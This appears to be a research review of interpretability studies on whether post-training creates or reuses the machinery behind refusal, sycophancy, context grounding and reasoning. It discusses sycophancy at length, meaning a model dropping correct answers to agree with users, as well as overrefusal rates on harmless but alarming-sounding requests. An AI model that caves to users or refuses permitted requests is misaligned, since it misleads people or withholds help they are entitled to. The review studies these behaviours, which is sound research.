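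However, strong steering makes differences between directions hard to see, because the model refused nearly everything at the reported strengths. The differences were clearer in interventions that reduce refusal. Those using the direction for safety-related refusals had little effect on the other kinds, and the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete or unsupported requests. So refusal has several parts, and researchers studying what training installs need to specify which part they mean.

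### Does reasoning supervision install a pathway?

The most explicit claim of installation comes from *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, which used three methods to train three base models to refuse. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from chosen and rejected answers as DPO does, but without a reference model. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the second is the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

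| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 / 6 | 48 / 60 | 45 / 43 | 22 / 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59 / 0.4 | 44 / 36 | 39 / 0.8 | 3 / 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51 / 17 | 35 / 62 | 37 / 24 | 19 / 32 |

The paper computed a refusal direction for every version. In all three families, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning-training direction. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after reasoning training. The paper infers that reasoning supervision "installs a qualitatively distinct pathway".

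ORPO was trained on different data from the two SFT versions, although the paper describes the comparison as controlled, with only the training objective varying. Both SFT versions used 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them harmless and 4,000 from a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179, built by matching the safety prompts to the original dataset. Any difference between ORPO and the other methods, such as Gemma's very low rate of harmful answers, could come from the data.

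This problem does not affect the claim about reasoning, because that claim rests mainly on the contrast between the two SFT versions, which used the same prompts and settings. The similarity between SFT and ORPO is, if anything, more notable because their data differed.

But reasoning training changes what the model writes first. After ordinary SFT, the model refuses or complies right after the prompt, whereas after reasoning training, Gemma and Qwen write a passage of reasoning first. If the paper measured both at the end of the prompt, we would expect a weaker and more gradual refusal signal in the reasoning model because its answer is still several sentences away, even if it later uses exactly the same circuit. Measuring the reasoning model at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer, would test whether this timing explains the difference.

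The behaviour also differs. Gemma refused 36% of the harmless requests in the table after SFT and 0.8% after reasoning training. A model that doesn't distinguish alarming wording from real harm will represent harmful and harmless requests differently from a model that does, and that alone could rotate the direction.

The roles of individual components vary more across model families than the phrase "distinct pathway" implies. The paper patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find the components responsible for refusal. After reasoning training, MLPs had the largest effects in all three families, but the strongest MLP promoted refusal in Llama (a score of +0.90) and suppressed it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36). Qwen's refusal depended mostly on MLPs after all three kinds of training, so in that family the dominance of MLPs isn't specific to reasoning training.

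We also don't know how much of the difference is ordinary variation between runs, because the paper used the same random seed throughout and has no second run of SFT to compare with the first. When it resampled its data, the ranking of components was stable for reasoning training in Gemma (correlation 0.93), but much less so for SFT (0.45) and ORPO (0.39). Resampling can't show what another training run would have produced. Even without retraining, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance when the paper ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice.

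The three training conditions also don't include a placebo. A suitable one would pair each prompt with a reasoning passage of the same length from an unrelated prompt and leave the final answers unchanged. If training on these passages produced the same gradual signal, the cause would be writing a long passage before answering rather than the safety reasoning itself.

The largest gap in the evidence for installation is that the paper patches only the tuned models. It compares their directions with the base model's, but doesn't test whether the MLPs that matter after reasoning training could already do the same job in the base model. It reports that patching the first layer affected refusal in nearly every tuned model, and takes this as a sign that concepts of harm were there from pretraining. The results make it likely that reasoning training changes where and when a model computes a refusal.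 To show that it installs a pathway, researchers would need to repeat the training with several seeds and a placebo, then transfer the pathway's parts into the base model and find that the base model had no equivalent of its own.

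## Does post-training create the attention heads behind sycophancy?

A sycophantic model sides with the user at the expense of accuracy, for example by dropping a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Researchers usually blame preference tuning. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalises this explanation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an early source of the explanation, found mixed evidence for it when tracking a 52-billion-parameter assistant through reinforcement learning. The assistant became more likely to slant its feedback to please users and to give in to their wrong answers, but its tendency to repeat their mistakes showed no clear trend.

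### At which stage does sycophancy appear?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked whether sycophancy jumps during preference tuning, as it should if that stage is the main cause. They tested three open models, OLMo 3, Tulu-3 and SmolLM3, on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned one, and preference tuning raised the score in only four. Even before SFT, the base models agreed with a user's stated opinion about 72% of the time, compared with 80% to 92% afterwards. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) had already found that instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models echo users' opinions more, and that larger models did so more than smaller ones.

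OLMo 3 is also the main counterexample. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B version became more than twice as sycophantic during DPO. In that test, the model answers a factual question and the user then objects, for instance with "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." On the benchmarks Yang and colleagues used, DPO raised sycophancy by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

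The cause of the larger rise is hard to find in the preference data. When *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) removed 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe had flagged, sycophancy barely declined. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* offers an explanation. The tuned model's sycophancy depends on the sycophancy of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers, even if the answers are neutral.

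Sycophancy therefore appears to originate at different stages of training depending on the test. Researchers have to identify the components responsible for it to find out whether any stage created new circuits.

### Eight heads behind four kinds of hint

Gupta and colleagues looked for these components using multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, everyday situations and logic. Each question appears once unchanged and once with a cue that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The cue is a suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an earlier copy of the same question with a wrong label.

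A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and picks the cued option with it, and the caving rate is the share of its correct answers that switch in this way. This rate misses smaller shifts, so Gupta and colleagues also measured susceptibility, which is how much the cue raises the probability of the cued option $X$:

$$\Delta p_X=p(X\mid\text{with cue})-p(X\mid\text{without cue})$$

If a cue raises the probability of a wrong option from 10% to 35% while the right option stays at 50%, the model does not cave, but its susceptibility is 0.25.

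To find the heads responsible, they took questions on which a tuned model switched its answer when cued, and replaced one head's output at the last token with that head's output on the same prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many answers this restored, then patched the top eight together on other questions. This reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of the test questions had also been used to select the heads. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect is spread across more heads, and patching the top eight reversed only 44% of the switches.

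The four kinds of cue mostly act through the same attention heads. When Gupta and colleagues chose heads using three kinds and tested them on the fourth, intervening on those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches in the two models they tried.

The researchers divide the heads into readers and writers. A reader attends most often to the letter of the cued option. A writer usually attends most to something else, but patching it restores many answers. These names suggest that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers, but there is little direct evidence for this. The researchers tested the path only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when they held the writers fixed. Patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10, but only 3 with the writers fixed, so the writers also pass on signals from other heads.

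A reader head's attention is also ambiguous, because the cued letter appears both in the cue and among the answer options. Even without a cue, reader heads often attended most to a letter when the model was about to choose it, so some of this attention may be part of choosing an answer rather than reading the cue.

### Do the heads work in the base model?

If tuning had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their base-model weights should reduce caving. Gupta and colleagues copied the heads' query and output weights, which help determine where a head attends and what it outputs, from the base model into tuned models. The SFT version of Tulu-3 then caved on 81% to 82% of items, up from 80%. Copying the SFT model's first twelve layers into the base model raised caving in chat format from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can change the behaviour when it includes the relevant weights.

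The copy rules out the explanation that tuning changed caving through these heads' query and output weights. It doesn't show that the heads already followed cues in the base model, because they may have been inactive until tuning changed the input they receive from earlier layers. Copying the tuned heads into the base models is little help, because the base models answered only 3% and 17% of the questions correctly in chat format.

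Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested the heads in the base model itself. They also addressed a weakness in the eight-head result. Patching a head that simply selects the answer will restore the right answer, whatever made the model switch. To separate such heads from heads that carry the user's opinion, they used two altered versions of each question. The first adds a wrong opinion, and the second has no opinion but changes the correct letter by swapping it with the letter of a wrong option. Heads that select answers should matter in both versions, and heads that carry the opinion only in the first.

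In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the answer-selecting heads are in layer 17 and above, while the opinion heads are in earlier layers. On questions where the model always gave in, patching four opinion heads reduced how often it did so to 13.5%. The most important writer in the circuit that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama is in layer 17, so their circuit probably includes some general answer-selecting components.

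Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis in the base version of Llama. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten strongest answer-selecting heads. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. This is direct evidence that both groups of heads already had relevant functions before post-training.

The answer-selecting heads had almost exactly the same effect in both models, but the ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model had, on average, more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). This comparison probably overstates the change, because the heads were chosen for being strongest in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, the regression slope was 1.33. Part of the difference may also come from the input format, since the base model read plain text and the tuned model read chat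 format.

### How chat format hid the behaviour

A base model can answer so few questions correctly in chat format that it has few correct answers to give up, and Gupta and colleagues show how much this distorts results for sycophancy. They tested six pairs of models in both formats, using only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without the cue in that format. The table shows caving rates, or how often the models gave up those correct answers when given the cue.

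| Model | Chat: base | Chat: tuned | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% | 14% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |

In chat format, tuning seems to create caving in both Gemma models and in Llama. In plain text, the base versions of these three models cave more often than the tuned versions, although the difference for Gemma-2-2b could be chance. Only OLMo-2 caves more after tuning in both formats, and its plain-text increase is no longer significant when the researchers score the text the model writes instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

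Three months earlier, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that base models generally cave much less than aligned ones and that alignment tuning largely shapes this susceptibility. The three researchers behind the later study all worked on the earlier one, and they now suggest that comparing models in chat format may explain its conclusion.

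Lower caving after tuning doesn't have to mean that the cue has less influence. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds its answer $\hat a$ from how far a suggestion moves it:

$$\text{gap}=\log p(\hat a)-\log p(X)$$

$$\text{push}=\text{gap}_{\text{without suggestion}}-\text{gap}_{\text{with suggestion}}$$

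The model can switch to $X$ only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a base model starts with a gap of 2 and the suggestion pushes it by 2.5, it switches. If tuning raises the gap to 4 and the push to 3, the tuned model keeps its answer even though the suggestion moved it further. This could explain why Llama switches less in plain text after tuning while its opinion heads have a larger effect.

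Across 13 checkpoints from five model families, Yao and colleagues found that every base model already shifted its answers toward claims in the prompt. The order of influence among sources was the same in the base models as in their post-trained versions, with a professor's claim shifting answers more than an unreliable stranger's. Post-training changed how strongly each source influenced the models and made their answers firmer.

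### Two hundred examples that never mention a hint

If the heads already work in plain text, something must activate them in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. On questions chosen because Meta's tuned Llama had switched to the cued option, the new models picked that option 86% to 94% of the time. The full Tulu-3 SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Patching the eight heads from Meta's tuned model undid 54% to 73% of the new models' switches, while patching random sets of heads undid at most 3%.

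These percentages include questions the models got wrong without a cue, and there were more of these for the models trained on 200 examples than for the SFT model. But the result also held on a separate set of questions that the researchers chose without looking at any model's answers, where susceptibility was 0.47 both after 200 examples and for the full SFT model.

Even training on 200 examples of computer code raised caving to between 81% and 91%, although the eight heads accounted for less of it (37% to 58% of the switches). Code examples don't teach a model to flatter, so sycophantic training data can't be the main cause in this setting. Yang and colleagues suspect that such data contributes to sycophancy, because the datasets that most strongly activate a sycophancy direction are all SFT datasets. They don't claim that this shows causation, and sycophantic data may matter more for opinions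 and personal advice than for factual questions.

Gupta and colleagues produced part of the effect without changing the base model's weights, by putting eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question. On the separate set of questions, susceptibility in chat format rose from 0.06 to 0.14. When they wrote the same exchanges as questions and answers without the chat roles, susceptibility was 0.04. Among questions the base model could answer, it caved on 46% after the exchanges with chat roles and on none after those without.

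They then patched three reader heads and three writer heads in the base model on questions where the chat turns had caused a switch. Patching the six heads undid 53% of the switches, and the writer heads accounted for nearly all of that effect. This is stronger evidence than the weight copy, because the same heads produced the behaviour in a model that had never been through post-training. But it doesn't show that the chat roles alone are enough, because when the turns instead showed a user stating a wrong fact, the base model almost never gave either the correct or the cued answer.

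A final experiment more directly links the effect of training to the existing heads. The researchers averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' activations on prompts without cues, then added this average to the base model at layer 12. The base model then picked the cued option on 87% of test questions, compared with 78% for the SFT model and 18% for the base model with a random direction added. The steered model was less accurate without a cue, so the added direction does not reproduce everything SFT taught. Together, these experiments are consistent with chat training leading the model to treat a chat prompt as a question to answer, which triggers machinery that already followed hints in plain text.

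### The cue's effect grows in the last stage

Training for Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 ends with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Sycophancy is usually explained by raters' preference for agreement. Raters play no direct part in this stage, so that explanation gives little reason to expect sycophancy to increase. Gupta and colleagues compared each model before and after the stage, on questions that both checkpoints answered correctly without a cue. Susceptibility to the cue rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest increase was 0.116, in OLMo-2-7B on arithmetic, and most were well under 0.08. The models' confidence without the cue didn't reliably fall, so lower confidence probably doesn't explain the rise.

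The one exception was the 70B version of Tulu-3, which changed by −0.001. Its final stage altered the weights 45 times less than the same stage did in the 8B version, so this result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in large models. The study also lacks a placebo version of the final stage, such as training with random rewards, which would test whether the correctness of the answers matters. Not every recipe produces a highly susceptible model. Meta's tuned version of the same Llama base is 0.15 to 0.16 less susceptible than Tulu-3-8B.

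### Swapping attention between checkpoints

To find where in the network this increase arises, Gupta and colleagues ran the DPO and final checkpoints on the same prompt, then reran one of them with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. An attention pattern records how much each token draws on every earlier token. The six layers were 10 to 15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B, just below the first layer that contains a reader. The rerun checkpoint used its own weights for everything else.

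With $S$ for susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M=\frac{S_{\text{after swap}}-S_{\text{before swap}}}{S_{\text{other checkpoint}}-S_{\text{before swap}}}$$

For example, if susceptibility is 0.30 in the DPO model and 0.36 in the final one, and using the final model's patterns in the DPO model raises its susceptibility to 0.34, $M$ is 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67. In the real experiment, which used suggested-answer cues, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo. Answers to prompts without cues stayed correct.

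The controls for Tulu failed at first. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that swapping the middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping the strongest control. Any tested set without middle or reader layers counted as a control. But two random sets moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, as much as the middle layers did. Both sets included layer 17, which contains Tulu's main writer. Swapping that layer alone moved 0.64 to 0.68.

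For the second round, the researchers drew 20 new random sets per model that also left out the writer layer. None moved as much as 0.3 in either direction. This is good evidence that swapping arbitrary layers doesn't carry the effect over. It is weaker evidence that the middle layers are special, because the researchers decided to exclude layer 17 after seeing the first results and then reused the same questions. The evidence supports a wider region that contains both the middle layers and the writer layer. The swap also worked on two kinds of cue that weren't used to find the heads. It moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference in the three cases where the difference was measurable.

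Attention in those six layers also depends on the output of earlier layers, so a successful swap doesn't show that training changed the six layers' weights. Stronger attention from the readers to the cue can't fully explain the increase either. Adjusting only the readers' attention to match the other checkpoint brought susceptibility no closer to that checkpoint's level in Tulu, and just over a third of the way there in OLMo.

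The middle layers already affect susceptibility to the cue before post-training. In the Llama base model, on plain text, increasing their attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal level raised susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.23. The final stage therefore seems to strengthen a route that formed during pretraining, at least in these two models.

### Persuasion heads and lying heads

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found some of the same heads while studying persuasion. They gave models a persuasive passage in favour of a wrong option and looked for heads whose normal output would restore the right answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect, and it has the same position as the main writer in Llama-3.1-8B, the next version of the model. In OLMo-2-7B, the main persuasion head also matches the strongest head that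 Gupta and colleagues found.

Sun and colleagues found that each of these heads copies whichever option it attends to, so persuasion only has to redirect its attention. Restoring just the attention pattern of the Llama head raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output. Heads in earlier layers detect the persuasive keywords and mark the corresponding option, which draws the later head's attention. This agrees with the finding by Chen and colleagues that a model registers an opinion several layers before it selects an answer. Sun and colleagues studied only tuned models, so their work supports the description of the circuit but doesn't show whether it existed before post-training.

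Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) seems to contradict these studies. Pandey identified heads that respond both when a user states something false and when the model judges a false statement on its own. Switching these heads off in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged, whereas sycophancy fell when Chen and colleagues switched off their opinion heads.

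The two studies probably found different heads. Pandey compared prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right. Both contain an opinion, so the comparison picks out heads that respond to errors, and a model without them is less likely to object. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry the opinion. Even within Pandey's study, switching off the heads didn't always have the same effect. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered sycophancy by 61 points.

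Pandey also argues that the error-detecting circuit predates alignment. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7 of the 15 top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for judging false statements, far more than expected by chance. This shows a similar overlap in a base model, but not that the same heads are responsible for sycophancy after tuning. The ranking is also uncertain because it is based on how much each head's output changes. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching in Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was only 3 of 15.

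Post-training reduced sycophancy in three models without removing the signal that the user is wrong. Pandey used DPO to make Mistral and Gemma less sycophantic, and ran matched DPO on neutral pairs as a placebo. Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma, but a probe trained to detect sycophancy still detected false statements about as well as before. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51.

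### Giving way to "Are you sure?"

The case for reuse is much weaker when a user objects without offering an alternative than when a hint names an answer, as in the evidence above. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answer after being told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held that answer.

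The heads differ as well. Chen and colleagues found that in Llama, only 4 of the 10 most important early heads for a bare objection were also among the top 10 for a stated opinion. Several of the other six carry the model's original answer and appear to suppress it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes heads that focus on the user's disagreement, and steering them made models less likely to back down. Gupta and colleagues found partial overlap with their own circuit. Patching that circuit reversed 75% of the cases where Gemma-2-2b backed down and 44% in Llama, where only the writer heads contributed.

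Post-training might therefore have installed the heads that respond to a bare objection, but Chen and colleagues compared the base and tuned models only on stated opinions. To test this, someone would have to look for the suppressing heads in a base model and patch them there. The behavioural evidence isn't settled either. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier result in which small base models gave up their answers about half the time. And a base model may keep its answer because it copies earlier text, without treating the objection as something to respond to, in which case the format would again be hiding what the model can do.

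### Outside multiple choice

The circuit matters much less when the model writes its own answer. On open trivia questions, Gupta and colleagues could reverse only 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b by patching the circuit, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets. In Llama the figure was 7.1%, barely above the best random set. Chen and colleagues report that 8 of their 10 opinion heads carried over to open trivia questions. The two results are compatible, because a head can be among the ten most important and still account for little of the behaviour. The studies also tested different heads, and Gupta and colleagues measured whether the answer was restored, while Chen and colleagues measured a shift in the first token's score.

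The circuit is also not specific to pleasing people. Models use it to follow a mislabelled example as well as a user's opinion, and Gemma-2-2b also uses it to follow correct hints. Cutting attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal level removed 75% of the caving caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones. Pretraining may supply a general tendency to use claims in the prompt, which becomes sycophancy when the claim is a user's mistake.

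The claims about the last stage rest on even less evidence. They come from two families of models with public checkpoints, and the attention swaps used one pair from each, with fewer than 60 questions per pair. Gupta and colleagues also report that their results missed 13 preset criteria, including the first swap control. The evidence that the heads existed before post-training is stronger, because it comes from more models and from separate teams using different interventions.

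## Do DPO, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning use the same machinery?

A model that relies on claims in the prompt will sometimes repeat a user's mistake, but the same tendency is useful when the prompt contains a document more reliable than the model's memory. Context grounding means following the prompt when it conflicts with memory. If the model's memory places a company in Paris but the document places it in Lyon, a grounded model answers "Lyon". Gupta and Gupta trained one checkpoint in nine ways, then tested whether the runs that improved context grounding relied on heads and directions the checkpoint already had.

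### Nine runs from one checkpoint

They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through instruction tuning. Five runs used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each question, GRPO samples several answers (eight here), gives each a reward $r_i$, and compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

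Three more runs used SFT and one used DPO. To compare them, Gupta and Gupta took 4,000 facts and kept the 1,089 that the starting checkpoint could complete from memory. They then put a false version of each fact in the prompt and asked again. The table shows how much each run raised the update rate, a measure of how often a model follows the prompt rather than memory. The starting checkpoint had an update rate of 55.8%.

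| Run | Trained on | Change in update rate (points) | Top 8 heads shared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Questions with documents, rewarding correct answers | +1.1 | 8 |
| GRPO | The same, with a prompt that stresses the evidence | +3.6 | 8 |
| GRPO | The same as the first, plus a reward for citations | +0.4 | not tested |
| GRPO | The same as the first, plus a reward for using the documents | +1.8 | not tested |
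| GRPO | Conflicts, rewarding the prompt's answer | +0.8 | not tested |
| SFT | Examples without conflicts | +2.5 | 7 |
| SFT | A mixture of conflicts, ordinary examples and irrelevant documents | +4.4 | 7 |
| SFT | 78% conflicts | +6.2 | 7 |
| DPO | Preference pairs about conflicts | +8.7 | 7 |

All the runs answered the same questions, so they were compared using McNemar's test, a paired test that counts only the questions on which two models behave differently. It measures whether those differences lean one way. Suppose that after training, a model starts following the prompt on 60 questions and stops following it on 30 others. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time, however many questions showed no change.

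### Large gains from DPO, small ones from GRPO

Only the GRPO run with the evidence-stressing prompt improved significantly after correction for the number of GRPO runs, but its average gain over four random seeds was 1.7 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. For this run and the first in the table, Gupta and Gupta also tested whether the effect was smaller than 4.4 points, the part of the SFT gain that came from the conflicts, and found that it was. This is stronger evidence against an effect of that size than a non-significant result would be. The model did learn from GRPO, since its score on the kind of question it was trained on rose from 0.44 to 0.56.

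The likely problem is a weak training signal. On 61% of GRPO's training questions, all eight answers got the same reward, which made those questions uninformative. Gupta and Gupta tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model on 200 examples first, which made it produce the prompt's answer more often. But the share of uninformative questions stayed about the same, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points. They note that other researchers have improved grounding by directly rewarding the use of evidence, so the result applies to these GRPO recipes, not to reinforcement learning in general.

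DPO did best on ConFiQA, the dataset its preference pairs came from, where it raised the update rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. Four other models from three families reached 94% to 98%. These rates leave out answers that follow neither source. When a language model judged a sample of the answers instead, the share that followed the prompt rose from 46% to 70%.

DPO's lead doesn't show that its objective is better, because the runs also differed in data and amount of training. The DPO run used 4,500 preference pairs for three passes, while the SFT runs used 1,500 examples for two. On the paired test above, which used a different dataset, DPO led the best SFT run by only 2.5 points. Running SFT on the preferred answers from the same 4,500 pairs would separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

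### Did the improved models use existing machinery?

The six runs that Gupta and Gupta searched kept seven or eight of the starting checkpoint's top eight heads, as the table's last column shows. The recall task they used as a control shared none of these heads. In a 3-billion-parameter version, every run they tested shared all eight. The heads don't seem to be general copying machinery, since only one was among the model's ten strongest induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text.

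However, both GRPO runs also kept all eight heads, and they barely improved. The retained heads therefore show that training didn't replace this part of the mechanism, but they don't explain the large gains in other models.

The second piece of evidence is that training did not much rotate the direction in the model's activations that separates following the prompt from following memory. Before any training, Gupta and Gupta split conflict questions by which of the two the starting checkpoint followed, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 21 of 28. They calculated the direction again in four trained models, and its cosine similarity to the original was between 0.915 and 0.984. After 160 of 800 DPO steps, the model had made about 90% of its eventual gain on ConFiQA, and the similarity was still 0.98. We would expect this if training strengthened an existing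 signal.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the starting checkpoint and subtracted it from the trained models. The table shows how often each model followed the prompt on ConFiQA questions that it could answer from memory. They fixed the set of questions in advance, which avoids the fourfold measurement error found in their own audit.

| Model | Intervention | With the direction | With a random direction |
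|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Add 20 units | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| DPO | Subtract 50 units | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| Conflict SFT | Subtract 50 units | 26.7% | 67.2% |

Subtracting the direction more than cancels the gains from training. The starting checkpoint follows the prompt on 46.7% of its questions without any intervention, and the subtraction pushed both trained models below that rate, the SFT model far below. The 50 units subtracted are also about half the typical length of an activation in this model. The result shows that prompt-following in the trained models depends on the direction, but not that training produced its gains by strengthening it.

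A more precise test would run both models on the same prompt and replace only the DPO model's component along the direction with the starting checkpoint's value. If prompt-following fell back to about 47%, the gain would depend on that direction. If it stayed near the DPO model's level, training must have produced the gain some other way.

The best layer for the intervention also varies. In a DPO-trained Llama model, subtracting the direction at layer 15 lowered prompt-following by 19.6 points relative to subtracting a random direction, but subtracting it at layer 21 had no significant effect. Researchers who tested only layer 21 could have concluded that the direction didn't matter.

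### The missing 65%

On the same ConFiQA questions, the DPO model follows the prompt 75.9% of the time. Adding the direction to the starting checkpoint therefore recovers this share of DPO's gain:

$$\frac{56.9-46.7}{75.9-46.7}=\frac{10.2}{29.2}\approx 35\%$$

A stronger intervention doesn't recover the rest. At 30 units the share reaches 40%, but the change in the model's next-token probabilities exceeds Gupta and Gupta's limit, and at 40 units the benefit begins to shrink.

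Steering probably falls short partly because it adds the same vector at one layer for every question, while DPO can adjust many layers and respond differently to each question. The starting checkpoint also has other ways of favouring the prompt. Rewriting the document as something "Bob said" and asking for Bob's opinion raised prompt-following to 55.5% without any change to the model, which achieved about 30% of DPO's gain. Combining rewriting with steering raised it to 60.6%, achieving 48% of the gain, but this was not significantly better than rewriting alone.

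Gupta and Gupta also found a second direction, which tracks whether the prompt contains a document at all. When they removed the first direction from the activations, the second kept its effect in three of four tests. DPO could have used this existing signal too, so the missing 65% doesn't have to be new machinery. But some of it could be, and Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that one stable direction and one stable set of heads can't rule out new computation elsewhere.

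"Pre-existing" here means only that the heads and direction were present in the starting checkpoint. That checkpoint was already instruction-tuned, so they may come from that tuning rather than from pretraining. Repeating the head search on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B would help settle which. The audit is good evidence that SFT and DPO mostly reuse what was already in the starting checkpoint. It provides little evidence about how reinforcement learning improves a behaviour, because the GRPO runs produced almost no improvement.

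### Reasoning models trained in two ways

Reasoning models are a better test of reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning greatly improves their accuracy. Venhoff and colleagues compared models trained with it to distilled models, which learn by SFT on a stronger model's written reasoning. They sorted each tuned model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they trained a steering vector to make the base model choose the tuned model's next token where the two models disagreed. In the resulting hybrid, the tuned model determines when to steer the base model and with which vector.

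Three of their tuned models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reached similar accuracy. The table shows how much of each model's improvement the hybrid recovered on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Tuned model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 32% | 15% | 13% |
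| QwQ | SFT on reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 16% |

The successful hybrids need only occasional intervention. For the models trained only by reinforcement learning, the researchers steered about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of these pairs, replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the tuned model's choice of step also matters.

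This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning largely reuses reasoning steps the base model can already perform. The evidence that distillation installs new ones is weaker, because it rests on the failure of a small set of vectors added at one layer. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may simply be worse at capturing what distillation changed. The distilled models also learned to imitate another model's reasoning, while the models trained with reinforcement learning learned from answers they wrote themselves. SFT on a model's own correct answers might therefore look much more like reinforcement learning.

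Distilled models also reuse some of the base model's representations. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they took the average activation 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking and subtracted the overall average activation. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

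Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it backtrack about as much as adding the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The direction doesn't directly raise the score of words like "wait", so later layers must turn it into backtracking, and apparently only the distilled model's do. The study therefore shows that reasoning training reused a representation the base model already had but gave it a new effect on the model's writing.

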